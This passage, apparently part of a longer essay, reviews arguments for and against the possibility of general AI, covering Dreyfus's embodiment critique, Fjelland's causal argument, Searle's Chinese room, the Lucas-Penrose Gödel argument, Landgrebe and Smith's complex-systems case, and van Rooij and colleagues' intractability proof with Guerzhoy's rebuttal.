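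Whether engineers need childlike learning to build general AI depends on how well other methods work. For tasks on a computer, they have already made a lot of progress without it. For physical work, the answer is less certain. They might collect enough recordings from robots and simulations to make up for inefficient learning, as they did with text, or they might have to find a method that learns as much as a child does from as little data. The network trained on 132 hours of one child's video makes the second option look more practical than it did before, at least for basic vision.

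## The argument that a computer is not in the world

Hubert Dreyfus argued that people understand things because they live among them, with bodies that have needs and in a culture that gives objects their uses. A computer has no body, childhood or culture, so he thought it could not be intelligent in the way people are. If he was right, faster chips and more data will not give it that kind of intelligence.

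Dreyfus came to the subject as a young philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to *Hubert Dreyfus* (Brey, 2001), students told him that computers had made the theories of knowledge he was teaching obsolete. His brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, helped him get a job there assessing its AI research.

### Relevance and rules

The researchers Dreyfus assessed, led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, thought that intelligence consisted of manipulating symbols by formal rules. The symbol "dog" stands for dogs, but a program responds only to its form, much as a pupil can rearrange an equation without knowing what x stands for. Brey explains that this approach could succeed even if human minds don't work by rules, as long as someone could write down everything people know as rules that hold in any context, but Dreyfus denied that anyone could.

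One example in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) is betting on horses. Dreyfus accepted that a program might compare the horses' ages, jockeys and past results better than the average handicapper. But something unexpected can also decide a race, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod or a recent fight between the jockey and the owner. A program that checks every fact that might matter never finishes. If it ignores some of them, it will sometimes miss the one that decides the race. Programmers could add a second program to pick out the relevant facts, but that program would also need rules about relevance, and so on without end.

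The meaning of words depends on context in the same way. *Dreyfus on AI* (Sharkey, 2023) quotes Dreyfus's example of "stay near me", which can mean "press up against me" when said to a child in a crowd and "stand one mile away" when said to a fellow astronaut on the moon.

Philosophers call this the frame problem. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining, without magic, how a system can respond to what is relevant when relevance depends on context. In 1973 Marvin Minsky proposed storing descriptions of typical situations, which he called frames. With a frame for a child's birthday party, a program can predict cake and presents, but it must first identify the situation as a party. Physics World's *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* objects that there is no "frame of all frames" that would let a robot respond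 to every situation.

People can't consider every fact either. A bettor who hasn't heard about the jockey's fight will lose money too. Papert complained that Dreyfus credited people with vaguely "infinite" abilities. He also complained that whenever one method failed, such as searching a list item by item, Dreyfus concluded that no method could work.

### Skills that people can't put into words

Dreyfus thought that people use skill to judge what is relevant, and that much of this skill is tacit knowledge. The standard example, which Fjelland takes from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, is riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebars to the left, and the resulting curve brings the bicycle upright. For a given lean, the sharpness of the curve is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. At a lean of five degrees, the curve needs a radius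 of about 10.5 metres at 3 metres per second and about 42 metres at 6 metres per second. Few cyclists know this rule, and knowing it wouldn't help a wobbling beginner.

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the Dreyfus brothers described five stages in learning a skill. Learning to drive a car with manual gears illustrates them:

1. A novice changes gear at the speed the instructor has named.
2. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine.
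3. A competent driver chooses a goal, such as getting home quickly, and decides what to pay attention to.
4. A proficient driver feels that the car is going too fast for a wet bend, then works out whether to brake.
5. An expert feels it and slows down without working anything out.

On this account, experts don't run through the novice's rules very quickly and unconsciously. Experience of a great many situations has replaced the rules.

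Common sense may be a skill of this kind too. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggested in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988) that children learn how liquids and solids behave by playing with them for years, and may never form a theory of them. That would explain why researchers found it so hard to write down such a theory for a computer.

The brothers were more hopeful about neural networks, which don't need one. But they pointed out that any set of examples fits more than one rule, so a network can learn a rule that no person would have chosen. The network that detected snow instead of wolves learned such a rule. The brothers' earlier objection was about rules, but by 1988 they argued that, to generalise as people do, a network that learns from its own experience must share human needs, desires and emotions, and have a humanlike body.

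### Fjelland's argument from causes

In 2020 Fjelland gave the argument a new form, in which knowledge of causes connects intelligence to the world:

1. Human-like intelligence requires knowledge of causes.
2. Gaining knowledge of causes requires intervening in the world.
3. Computers can't intervene in the world, because they are not in it.
4. So computers can't have human-like intelligence, and AGI is impossible in principle.

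The first premise is easy to accept, because nobody can plan well without knowing what an action will cause. To illustrate the danger of relying on correlations, Fjelland describes a Google program that estimated the spread of flu from internet searches. In 2013 its estimate of doctor visits for flu-like illness was twice the official figure, probably because it relied partly on searches that rise every winter for reasons other than flu.

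Fjelland draws on *The Book of Why* (2018) by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie. Pearl distinguishes seeing that two things go together from doing something to find out what follows. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half with a mild form of a disease and half with a severe form, and doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases.

| | Took the drug and recovered | Took no drug and recovered |
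|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Severe cases | 160 of 400 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| All patients | 250 of 500 (50%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |

Someone who looks only at the totals sees that 50% of those who took the drug recovered, compared with 70% of the others, so the drug seems harmful. In Pearl's notation:

P(recovery | drug) = 50%

But the drug raised the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in both groups. If the doctors gave it to everyone, 90% of the mild cases and 40% of the severe ones would recover:

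P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%

If they gave it to nobody, the figure would be 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%. The drug therefore helps, although the totals suggest the opposite.

### Whether causal knowledge requires intervention

The 65% figure came from the hospital's existing records, without any experiment. The calculation is valid if severity is the only thing that affects both who gets the drug and who recovers. Pearl is well known for working out when people can calculate the results of an action from observations. But if the hospital had not recorded severity, even a billion such records would not reveal the mistake.

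People often learn about causes without intervening. For example, they learned that the Moon causes the tides without moving it. Fjelland's own examples include research on smoking and John Snow's study of cholera in London. Smoking researchers could not wait decades for a trial, so they compared people who had lung cancer with people who did not. Snow, a physician, compared the customers of two water companies without changing anyone's water supply. He found 315 deaths per 10,000 households among customers of the company that drew from a polluted part of the Thames, and 37 among customers of the other.

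When an experiment is necessary, someone else can do it. A medical student learns which drugs work by reading about trials, and a language model can learn from the same reports. The second premise is therefore true only in the weaker sense that someone, not necessarily the learner, often has to intervene.

*Glamour muscles* (2023) treats a machine's control over what it observes as a matter of efficiency, and concludes that a program without a body needs only a sufficiently large dataset of "relevant observables". But in the hospital example, the relevant observables include severity. If nobody has recorded it, a learner that can act could make the two groups comparable by tossing a coin to decide who gets the drug, while one that can only read has to wait for someone else to do this. So the ability to act can matter for more than efficiency, especially in situations nobody has studied.

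### Whether computers can intervene

Computers could already act and observe the results before Fjelland wrote, and even before the Dreyfus brothers' book. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) describes Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s that perceived its surroundings, built a model of them, made a plan and carried it out. Today's software agents routinely intervene. An agent can test whether a line of code is causing an error by deleting the line and running the program again. GPT-6 Astra had to find out by experiment what the controls did in the ARC games.

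Fjelland can reply that being in the world takes more than this. He writes that computers would have to "grow up, belong to a culture, and act in the world", and no robot has done all of that. But a robot doesn't need a culture to flip a switch and discover that the switch controls a lamp. If being in the world means being able to act, the third premise is false. If it means living something like a human life, the premise is true of today's machines, but the argument doesn't show that knowledge of causes requires such a life.

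Pearl and Mackenzie don't share Fjelland's conclusion. They think computers can't yet reason about causes because they lack a model of reality, and that researchers should work out how to give them this ability. Fjelland objects that nobody can have a model of reality, since every model simplifies. But people's models also simplify, and people can still reason about causes.

He also made the testable prediction that computers cannot pass the Turing test because they are not in the world. As evidence, he described asking Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot, whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands. Mitsuku called the question dumb but could not explain why. Five years later, GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version of the test, and its lack of a body did not reveal that it was a machine. A longer or more searching test would be harder to pass.

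Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, kept to his view after the release of GPT-4. He argues that a computer can't tell an object from a representation of it, so chatbots will always be unreliable. Models do still state falsehoods with confidence. But an agent can distinguish an object from its representation in a practical way, by checking whether a file exists instead of trusting a note that mentions it. Its remaining errors are a reason for caution about today's systems, but they aren't enough to show that every future system will be unreliable.

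### Tacit knowledge outside games

Fjelland granted that AlphaGo had learned tacit knowledge, but limited the point to idealised worlds, which he thinks are fundamentally different from the world people live in. This limit was reasonable for AlphaGo, because Go is played on a board of 361 points, its rules never change, and it is clear which objects belong to the game, whereas almost anything in a kitchen might matter.

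Networks have since gone well beyond board games. Already in 2020, Fjelland described telling cats from dogs as a largely tacit skill that both people and networks learn from examples, and photographs of pets are not an idealised world. The closest modern equivalent of Dreyfus's horse race is a forecasting contest, because any fact in the news might affect the answer. In the summer of 2026, the best AI systems were statistically level with professional forecasters.

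A language model avoids the endless search for relevant facts because it has learned from a vast number of examples what tends to matter, without anyone listing the relevant facts or stating the rules. This is close to how the Dreyfus brothers described human experts. They may have been right about how skill works but wrong that a computer couldn't acquire it.

The ability is incomplete, though. Epoch AI's staff found that the leading models of November 2026 had trouble picking out the main findings of their research, which is a failure to judge relevance. Robots also lack much of people's tacit manual skill.

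Fjelland also objects that people select the data and that the data are ultimately numbers. The point about numbers proves little, because a brain also receives the world in coded form, as electrical signals from the eyes and ears. The point about selection is more serious, because a model's sense of what matters comes largely from text written by people who have bodies and cultures. But a skill learned from text is still useful, just as someone can learn a lot about a desert from travellers' books. This reliance on text may become a weakness where people have written nothing useful.

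### Whether a body is necessary

The Philosopher's *Artificial bodies and the promise of abstraction* notes that "embodiment" has a surprising variety of meanings. A body can provide information or a means of acting. It can also give someone needs, such as thirst, that make some things matter more than others.

Severe physical disability is strong evidence that intelligence doesn't depend on being able to move about. The French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby wrote a memoir after a stroke left him able to move little more than one eyelid. An assistant recited the alphabet, and he blinked at the letter he wanted. He had lived an ordinary life before the stroke, so his case shows only that intelligence can survive the loss of movement. People with severe paralysis from birth are better evidence, since many of them learn to speak or use a communication aid, and go on to study and work.

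But all these people have living bodies, with feelings and needs, and other people who respond to them. A defender of Dreyfus can therefore drop the requirement of movement and keep that of needs. That would be a change from 1988, when Dreyfus and Dreyfus included "appropriate physical movements" among the things a network must have.

Needs help people judge relevance. Thirst, for example, makes a glass of water matter. A goal set by someone else can also make things relevant, because an agent told to find the cheapest train will treat prices as relevant without wanting to go anywhere. This works less well when nobody can state the goal. Dreyfus pointed out that a need may begin as a vague sense that something is unsatisfactory, and that people may learn what they needed only when they find what relieves it. A writer who keeps revising a page until it feels right is in this position. A machine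 can test versions against a reader's reactions, but it is less clear that a machine without needs of its own could revise the page alone.

Several papers reply to the claim that intelligence requires a body. *The Embeddings World and Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) argues that programs can have a world of their own, made of embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or an object, and things with similar meanings or uses get similar lists. The embeddings capture many relationships between things, but they are still a description. If someone moves a cup, its embedding doesn't change, so a robot fetching the cup also needs a camera.

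*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) makes a better case. It accepts that a mind's symbols must be connected to something beyond themselves, but argues that a simulated environment could provide this connection. It concedes that AI will probably arise first in machines with bodies, because a detailed and consistent simulation is hard to build. It also argues that intelligence does not require physical intuition. That is plausible for a machine that works only with software, but a machine that had to match people at housework would need an equivalent of physical intuition.

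*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) finds good evidence that people's concepts grow out of sensing and moving, but concludes that the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that general intelligence requires a body. That conclusion is right, because although most people learned what "heavy" means by lifting things, a machine might learn to use the word and plan around heavy objects in some other way. The evidence so far suggests that a body is a very useful source of information and practice, and that a machine needs some kind of body to do physical work, but not to reason.

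### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle offered a different argument, which many people confuse with Dreyfus's. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself alone in a room with a large book of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the book to match the characters by shape and copy out other characters in reply. The instructions are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer running a program also handles symbols by their form alone, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

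The most common reply is that Searle is only part of the system, and that the whole system of man, book and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised the book and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics respond that the memorised program might form a second system in his head, whose understanding he doesn't share.

Another reply is to put the program in a robot, whose cameras and arms would connect the symbols to real things. This is the obvious remedy if computers fail because they are not in the world. Searle thought it would change nothing, since the cameras would only send more symbols into the room.

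A third reply describes a program that copies every nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle said this would only simulate understanding, and a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. *Machines of Meaning* asks in response whether an artificial heart is a simulation of a heart, and whether people with artificial limbs walk. An artificial heart pumps blood, so some imitations do the job of the original. The disagreement is about whether copying the brain's signals would produce understanding, as an artificial heart pumps blood, or only simulate it, as a computer simulates a storm.

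*Machines of Meaning* reports that the philosopher Margaret Boden objected to Searle's description of programs. She argued that a running program is more than a pattern of symbols because it makes a machine do things, and that this gives it "a toehold in semantics". On this view, a robot's symbol for a hamburger could refer to hamburgers because the robot uses it to find and handle them. Searle's supporters can accept all of Boden's claims about the robot's behaviour and still deny that the robot understands.

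The Chinese room argument therefore doesn't rule out AGI if AGI is defined as a range of abilities. Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a person's. If someone built a machine that could do every job, learn every skill and run a household, he could consistently say that it understood nothing. He also regarded the brain as a kind of biological machine, and accepted that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could understand.

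### What is left of "never"

Dreyfus, unlike Searle, made claims about what computers would fail to do. In 1965 he called guessing riddles, translating natural languages and recognising varied or distorted patterns "totally intractable" for digital computers. Computers now do all of these, so that claim was wrong. It was much closer to the truth for programs that consist of rules written by people. Fjelland reports that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, suggested that Dreyfus should have called his 1972 book *What First-Order Logical Rule-Based Systems Without Learning Can't Do*.

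Dreyfus did not rule out all intelligent machines, even in 1965. He expected that they would have to be non-digital, with the human brain as the only existing model. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who failed to turn lead into gold by chemical means. But he noted that people did eventually make gold from lead, once they could work on the atomic nucleus. The comparison supports the view that AI researchers needed a different method, but not the much stronger claim that they could never succeed.

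The remaining gaps are mostly in the areas where he and his brother thought experience mattered most. Machines still lack much of people's manual skill, can't yet build up tacit knowledge over years of work, and depend heavily on people to decide what matters. These gaps are good reasons to doubt that AI already matches people in everything. They would be reasons to think it never will only if someone could show that no machine can overcome them. The fact that machines lack a childhood and a culture doesn't show that, since engineers may find other ways to provide what people get from both.

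Dreyfus also conceded that, in principle, "a digital computer can simulate any physical information processing system". He thought this was useless in practice, because nobody knew the equations that describe the brain and solving them would take far too long. If he was right about the principle, being digital doesn't prevent a computer from having general intelligence. Fjelland now rejects even the principle, endorsing Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's argument that no mathematical model can capture a system as complex as the brain.

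## Attempts to prove that general AI is impossible

A sound proof that AGI is impossible would rule out even machines that nobody has designed yet, which seventy years of failed forecasts can't do. Three prominent attempts at such a proof draw on mathematics. One is Landgrebe and Smith's argument about complex systems, another relies on a theorem about the limits of formal proof, and the third relies on the theory of which problems computers can solve in a reasonable time. Each needs a premise that connects the mathematics to human intelligence, and critics have mostly attacked that premise.

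### Gödel's theorem and human insight

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of elementary arithmetic has true statements that it cannot prove, a result known as his first incompleteness theorem. A formal system is a set of axioms, or starting statements, with rules for deriving further statements. The rules are exact enough for a computer to check every step of a proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

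Gödel gave every statement and every proof a code number, which turned claims about proofs into claims about numbers. For any such system S, he could then construct an arithmetical statement G that amounts to "S cannot prove G". If S proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, because checking a proof takes only arithmetic. That would contradict G, making S inconsistent. So if S is consistent, it can't prove G, and G is therefore true.

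The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this puts the human mind beyond any computer. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, developed the argument in two books, published in 1989 and 1994. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism*, an essay that argues against AGI, gives a version that runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a program M can prove exactly the arithmetical truths that an ideal human mathematician can prove.
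2. If M never proves anything false, there is a true statement G that M cannot prove.
3. The mathematician can see that M never proves anything false.
4. So she can see that G is true, although M cannot prove it.
5. The same reasoning applies to every other program, so no program can match her.

The argument depends on the mathematician knowing that M proves nothing false. Without that knowledge, she can say only that G is true if M is consistent, and M can prove that too. But M can't prove that it is consistent, according to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) cites a related result by Martin Löb that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove that everything it proves is true. If the mathematician's reasoning is equivalent to M's, she has the same limitation, unless she has some other way of knowing that her own reasoning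 is free of error. Lucas's argument assumes that she has one, which is most of what he needed to prove.

Mathematicians have been wrong about consistency. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the system that Gottlob Frege had carefully built as a foundation for arithmetic. A program equivalent to one person's mathematical reasoning might have billions of instructions. If that person read it, she might be unable to tell whether it was consistent, or even that it described her own mind.

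According to Against Professional Philosophy, Penrose answered the objection that people make mistakes by arguing that they can usually correct their errors through reflection, whereas a formal system can't escape the limit that Gödel found. But correcting some errors doesn't guarantee that none remain, and a program can also check and revise its work. Penrose's argument needs a mathematician who never accepts a false statement and knows that she never does. No such person exists, so the argument shows at most that programs fall short of an ideal.

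Strengthening the program doesn't settle the dispute. A programmer can add "M is consistent" to M's axioms, and the new system can then prove G. The new system has its own unprovable statement, but the programmer can add another axiom to prove that one, and one program can keep adding such axioms automatically. As Lucas's supporters can point out, this program must also have an unprovable truth, but a person can recognise it only by knowing that the whole growing collection of axioms is consistent. Lucas's argument therefore still depends on the same assumption.

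Missing one particular truth isn't a sign of lower intelligence. Take the sentence "Maria will never believe this sentence." If Maria believes it, she is wrong. If she never believes it, it is true. Everyone else can then correctly say so, but that doesn't make them more intelligent than she is.

An AGI wouldn't have to match an ideal mathematician, since most people have never proved anything like Gödel's statement. Penrose also allows that human thought may be a kind of computation that an ordinary computer can't carry out, as Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. If the brain uses such a process, engineers might be able to build a device that uses it too.

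AI systems solved a series of famous open problems in 2026, but their proofs don't refute Lucas and Penrose's argument. It is compatible with a machine proving any number of hard theorems, as long as there is some truth the machine can't prove. Lean, the program that checked several of the new proofs, works within a formal system, so nobody had reason to think those theorems were beyond every machine. However, the fact that programs found these proofs does count against a more popular version of the argument, in which finding a deep proof takes a flash of insight that no program could have.

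### Systems without stable statistics

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2022) base their argument on the brain rather than on logic. They distinguish complex systems from complicated ones. A car engine is complicated, but engineers can write equations for how it behaves. A complex system, in their sense, evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts, and has no fixed range of possible states. In a review of the book, Saba (2022) called their argument perhaps the strongest ever made against human-level AI.

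Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their premises in order to criticise them. In shortened form, the argument is:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
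4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith returned to the argument in October 2026. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, use the idea of ergodicity to explain why complex systems resist modelling. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run is the same as the average over all possible runs:

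(1 ÷ T) × ∫ X(t) dt → E[X] as T grows

- X(t) is the quantity that someone measures at time t, and T is the length of the run.
- The left-hand side is the average over time within a single run.
- E[X] is the average over all possible runs.

Rolling a fair die is ergodic. One person who rolls it 6,000 times will average about 3.5, and so will 6,000 people who roll it once each. A single long record is therefore a good guide to what will happen to anyone.

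Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite case with a bet devised by Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies the player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor is

0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05

which suggests growth of 5% per round. Someone who starts with £100 has £225 after two wins, £90 after one win and one loss in either order, and £36 after two losses. The average of these four equally likely results is £110.25, as the 5% figure predicts, but three of the four players have lost money.

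Over many rounds, a player wins about half the time, so the typical factor per round is

√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

and the typical player loses about 5% per round. After 100 rounds, the average over all possible players is about £13,150, because a very few have become enormously rich. The typical player has 52 pence.

Machine learning relies on past examples to represent future ones. Developers use a model's average error on a set of examples to estimate how well it will do later. The estimate is reliable only if later cases come from the same distribution, with the same kinds of case turning up about as often as before. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing situations unlike those in any sample, so a low error in training doesn't guarantee that a model will do well later.

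### Whether an unstable world defeats machines

The bet is a good example of a non-ergodic process, but it's easy to model. A learner that recorded only one player's money would be misled, whereas one that recorded the multipliers would find 1.5 and 0.6 coming up equally often throughout the game and could work out both averages. Landgrebe and Smith reply that real complex systems lack this kind of regularity. So the failure of averages can't be the whole obstacle, and they also have to show that the real world has too few stable patterns for a machine to learn, although science has found many, from the laws of motion to the way diseases spread.

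People live in the same changing world, where the future may not resemble their past experience. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. They are also materialists, so they hold that this ability is entirely physical. By their own account, then, at least one kind of physical system copes with a world that has no stable statistics. The changing world can't by itself make AGI impossible, so their argument has to depend on something about brains that engineers can never reproduce.

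Landgrebe and Smith also hold machines to a higher standard than people meet. They argue in their book that inexact predictions are not enough for an AGI that replaces people at complex tasks in natural surroundings. Rapaport asks whether people always make exact predictions in such surroundings, and they plainly don't. Landgrebe and Smith also want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers are far less reliable than that, so Rapaport suggests comparing the two by their total number of serious accidents instead.

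In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the evidence that machines are becoming more general. They cite OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. The company had examined 138 problems that a strong model didn't solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Leading models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. These findings are a good reason to distrust the test, but Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that a flawed test doesn't show that an ability is missing.

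Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on tests that are constantly renewed with material unavailable during training. Forecasting contests are close to such a test, and their questions concern the changing world the two authors describe. AI systems' success in these contests is evidence against the claim that machines can't handle anything new, though it doesn't amount to general intelligence.

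### Whether AGI needs a model of the brain

The premise that engineers must emulate a brain is easier to attack. Rapaport distinguishes simulating a behaviour (producing the same results by any method) from emulating it (producing them in the same way). A pocket calculator gets the same sums as a schoolchild without copying the child's thoughts. People also differ, so there is no standard human brain to copy. Rapaport reports a colleague's observation that an AGI only has to come within the range of human intelligence. That doesn't require predicting what a particular brain will do next.

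Brains evolved through variation and selection, without anyone having a mathematical model of them, and engineers train language models without writing equations for conversation. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that a trained network is itself a mathematical model and can't capture all of human behaviour. That may be true, but a machine could match the breadth of human abilities without capturing everything people do.

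Rapaport also finds a gap in the claim that no adequate model can exist. The book concludes that complex systems don't meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model, but this doesn't rule out types that nobody has invented yet. He adds that the book comes close to defining complex systems as systems that nobody can model predictively. That definition would make the conclusion true by definition but leave open whether the brain is such a system. The complex-systems specialists whom Landgrebe and Smith cite describe these systems as algorithmic and reject the idea that they are incomprehensible.

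### Whether a computer could simulate a brain

Defenders of AGI often appeal to physics:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. A suitable computer can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as anyone likes.
3. So a suitable computer can simulate a brain, including its intelligence.

The physicist David Deutsch proposed the second premise in 1985, with a universal quantum computer in mind. Philosophers call it the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. It is stronger than the older Church-Turing thesis, which covers only what a person could calculate by following mechanical instructions.

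Landgrebe and Smith answer that Deutsch's principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. They add that simulating a brain requires not only a computer but also the right equations and the exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings that exchange energy and information with the brain. Nobody has this information, and they think nobody could obtain it. They argue that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict what happens in an open environment.

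The principle is indeed unproven, and nobody could measure every particle in a brain. But being unable to measure them all would rule out a simulation only if the simulation had to follow each one. Weather forecasters don't track individual air molecules, and a simulation of a calculator can give the right answers without tracking its electrons. Nobody knows how much detail a working simulation of a brain would need. It might be far less than the position of every particle, though it could still be more than anyone can measure.

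Their point about a single course of events doesn't help their argument. A person's life is also a single course of events, and people are intelligent without being able to predict an open environment. If a simulated brain received information from cameras and microphones and responded as a person would, its intelligence would be as general as that person's, even if it predicted the world no better than people do.

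Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody can obtain the necessary models in practice, which they accept is compatible with simulation being possible in principle. Their conclusion is therefore much weaker than a mathematical impossibility. They have good reasons to think that copying a brain particle by particle will never be practical, but engineers don't have to build AGI that way.

### Learning human behaviour from examples

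The most precise of the three arguments comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They argue that nobody can create an artificial mind in practice by learning from data, because the task is intractable. They accept, for the sake of argument, that human thought is a form of computation, so they don't claim that an artificial mind is impossible in principle.

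A problem is tractable if the work needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size n, such as n². The work for an intractable problem grows faster, often exponentially. For a problem of size 100, n² is 10,000 steps, which a computer completes almost instantly, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take some 40,000 years at a billion billion steps per second.

Van Rooij and her colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that meets a very low standard:

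Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

- s is a situation, written as a string of n ones and zeros.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains the ones a person might show in situation s. The vertical bars mean the number of behaviours in a set.
- Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] is the probability that the program chooses a human-like behaviour.
- |Bₛ| ÷ |B| is the probability of doing so by guessing.
- ε(n) (epsilon) is a small margin, which may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

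If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, so the program only has to beat 1% by the margin. Dr. Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

To show that this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved intractable. In that problem, someone receives many strings of ones and zeros, each labelled 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to work out which. This is hard because labels that follow a hidden rule can look random to anyone who doesn't know the rule, just as a well-encrypted message does.

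The proof then works by contradiction:

1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast method that solves her problem.
2. Give it the examples from Hirahara's problem, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples, repeat the process several times, and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If not, there is very probably no such program.
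5. This would be a fast solution to Hirahara's problem, which is intractable, so Dr. Ingenia can't have such a method.

Van Rooij and her colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades can only be "decoys" that resemble human minds on the surface. Van Rooij and Guest go further in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the Sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning.

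### Guerzhoy's objection

The proof applies Dr. Ingenia's method to examples that may have nothing to do with people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies this as the central mistake. Van Rooij and her colleagues describe the problem as learning from examples of human behaviour, but the proof lets the data follow any pattern that an efficient process could generate. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail completely on Hirahara's examples.

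Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can use. A learner predicting people's chess moves can ignore every illegal move, and one predicting their sentences can ignore nearly all random strings of letters. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every pattern of this very broad kind, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the patterns such methods can't learn.

Guerzhoy tests the reasoning by applying it to other tasks. If the proof worked, someone could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and prove that no practical method can learn to classify the photographs. But a neural network learned to do so in 2012. The same reasoning would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones, which is trivial.

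One possible repair is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour must include patterns that nobody can learn. For example, a person can encrypt a message with a secret random key, and no learner could predict the result. But another person couldn't predict it either, so failing at this wouldn't make a machine less intelligent than people. Guerzhoy adds that people may mostly follow well-known algorithms. Algorithms are much easier to learn if the training data include the instructions or the intermediate steps.

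Van Rooij and her colleagues do limit the patterns to those that an efficient process can generate. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij considers this limit significant, but he points out that it still allows data no person would ever produce. Van Rooij and Guest's later paper repeats the intractability claim without mentioning his objection. The journal that published the original proof has since published his reply.

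Children's learning is another reason to doubt the conclusion. Within a few years, children learn to speak and act in human ways from a limited sample of other people's behaviour. If human thought is computation, as van Rooij and her colleagues assume, some computational process already does this. Children are born with structure that helps them learn, which supports Guerzhoy's point that the right starting structure can make a hard learning problem manageable. He claims only that nobody has proved engineers can't find such a structure, not that they will.

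Intractability is also a weaker obstacle than it sounds. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* notes that complexity results mostly concern methods that solve every case of a problem, as the problem grows without limit. Finding the shortest route through a list of places is intractable in this sense, yet programs have done it for 85,900 points. The proof about Dr. Ingenia gives no problem size at which learning human behaviour would become impractical. It also depends on an assumption about computation, closely related to P ≠ NP, which Guerzhoy describes as widely believed but unproven. Roughly, P ≠ NP means that some problems whose answers a computer can check quickly cannot be solved quickly.

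### The case for possibility

The main argument that AGI is possible is that people are physical systems with general intelligence, so the laws of nature allow some arrangements of matter to be generally intelligent. AGI is therefore possible unless something prevents engineers from ever making an arrangement with the same abilities.

Someone who believes that the mind is not physical can reject this argument. Landgrebe and Smith can't, because they are materialists, and neither can Searle, who regarded the brain as a biological machine. They would have to explain why engineers can never build such a system when nature can produce one, and a lack of knowledge explains only why engineers can't build one now.

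The argument supports the claim that some artificial system could be intelligent more strongly than the claim that a digital computer could be. The claim about digital computers also requires the premise that ordinary computation can reproduce whatever the brain does to make people intelligent. Penrose rejects that premise, and Deutsch's unproven principle would support it only if an ordinary computer could do the quantum computer's work in this case. But the premise is plausible, since computers already do many things that once seemed to need a human mind, and none of the three arguments has refuted it.

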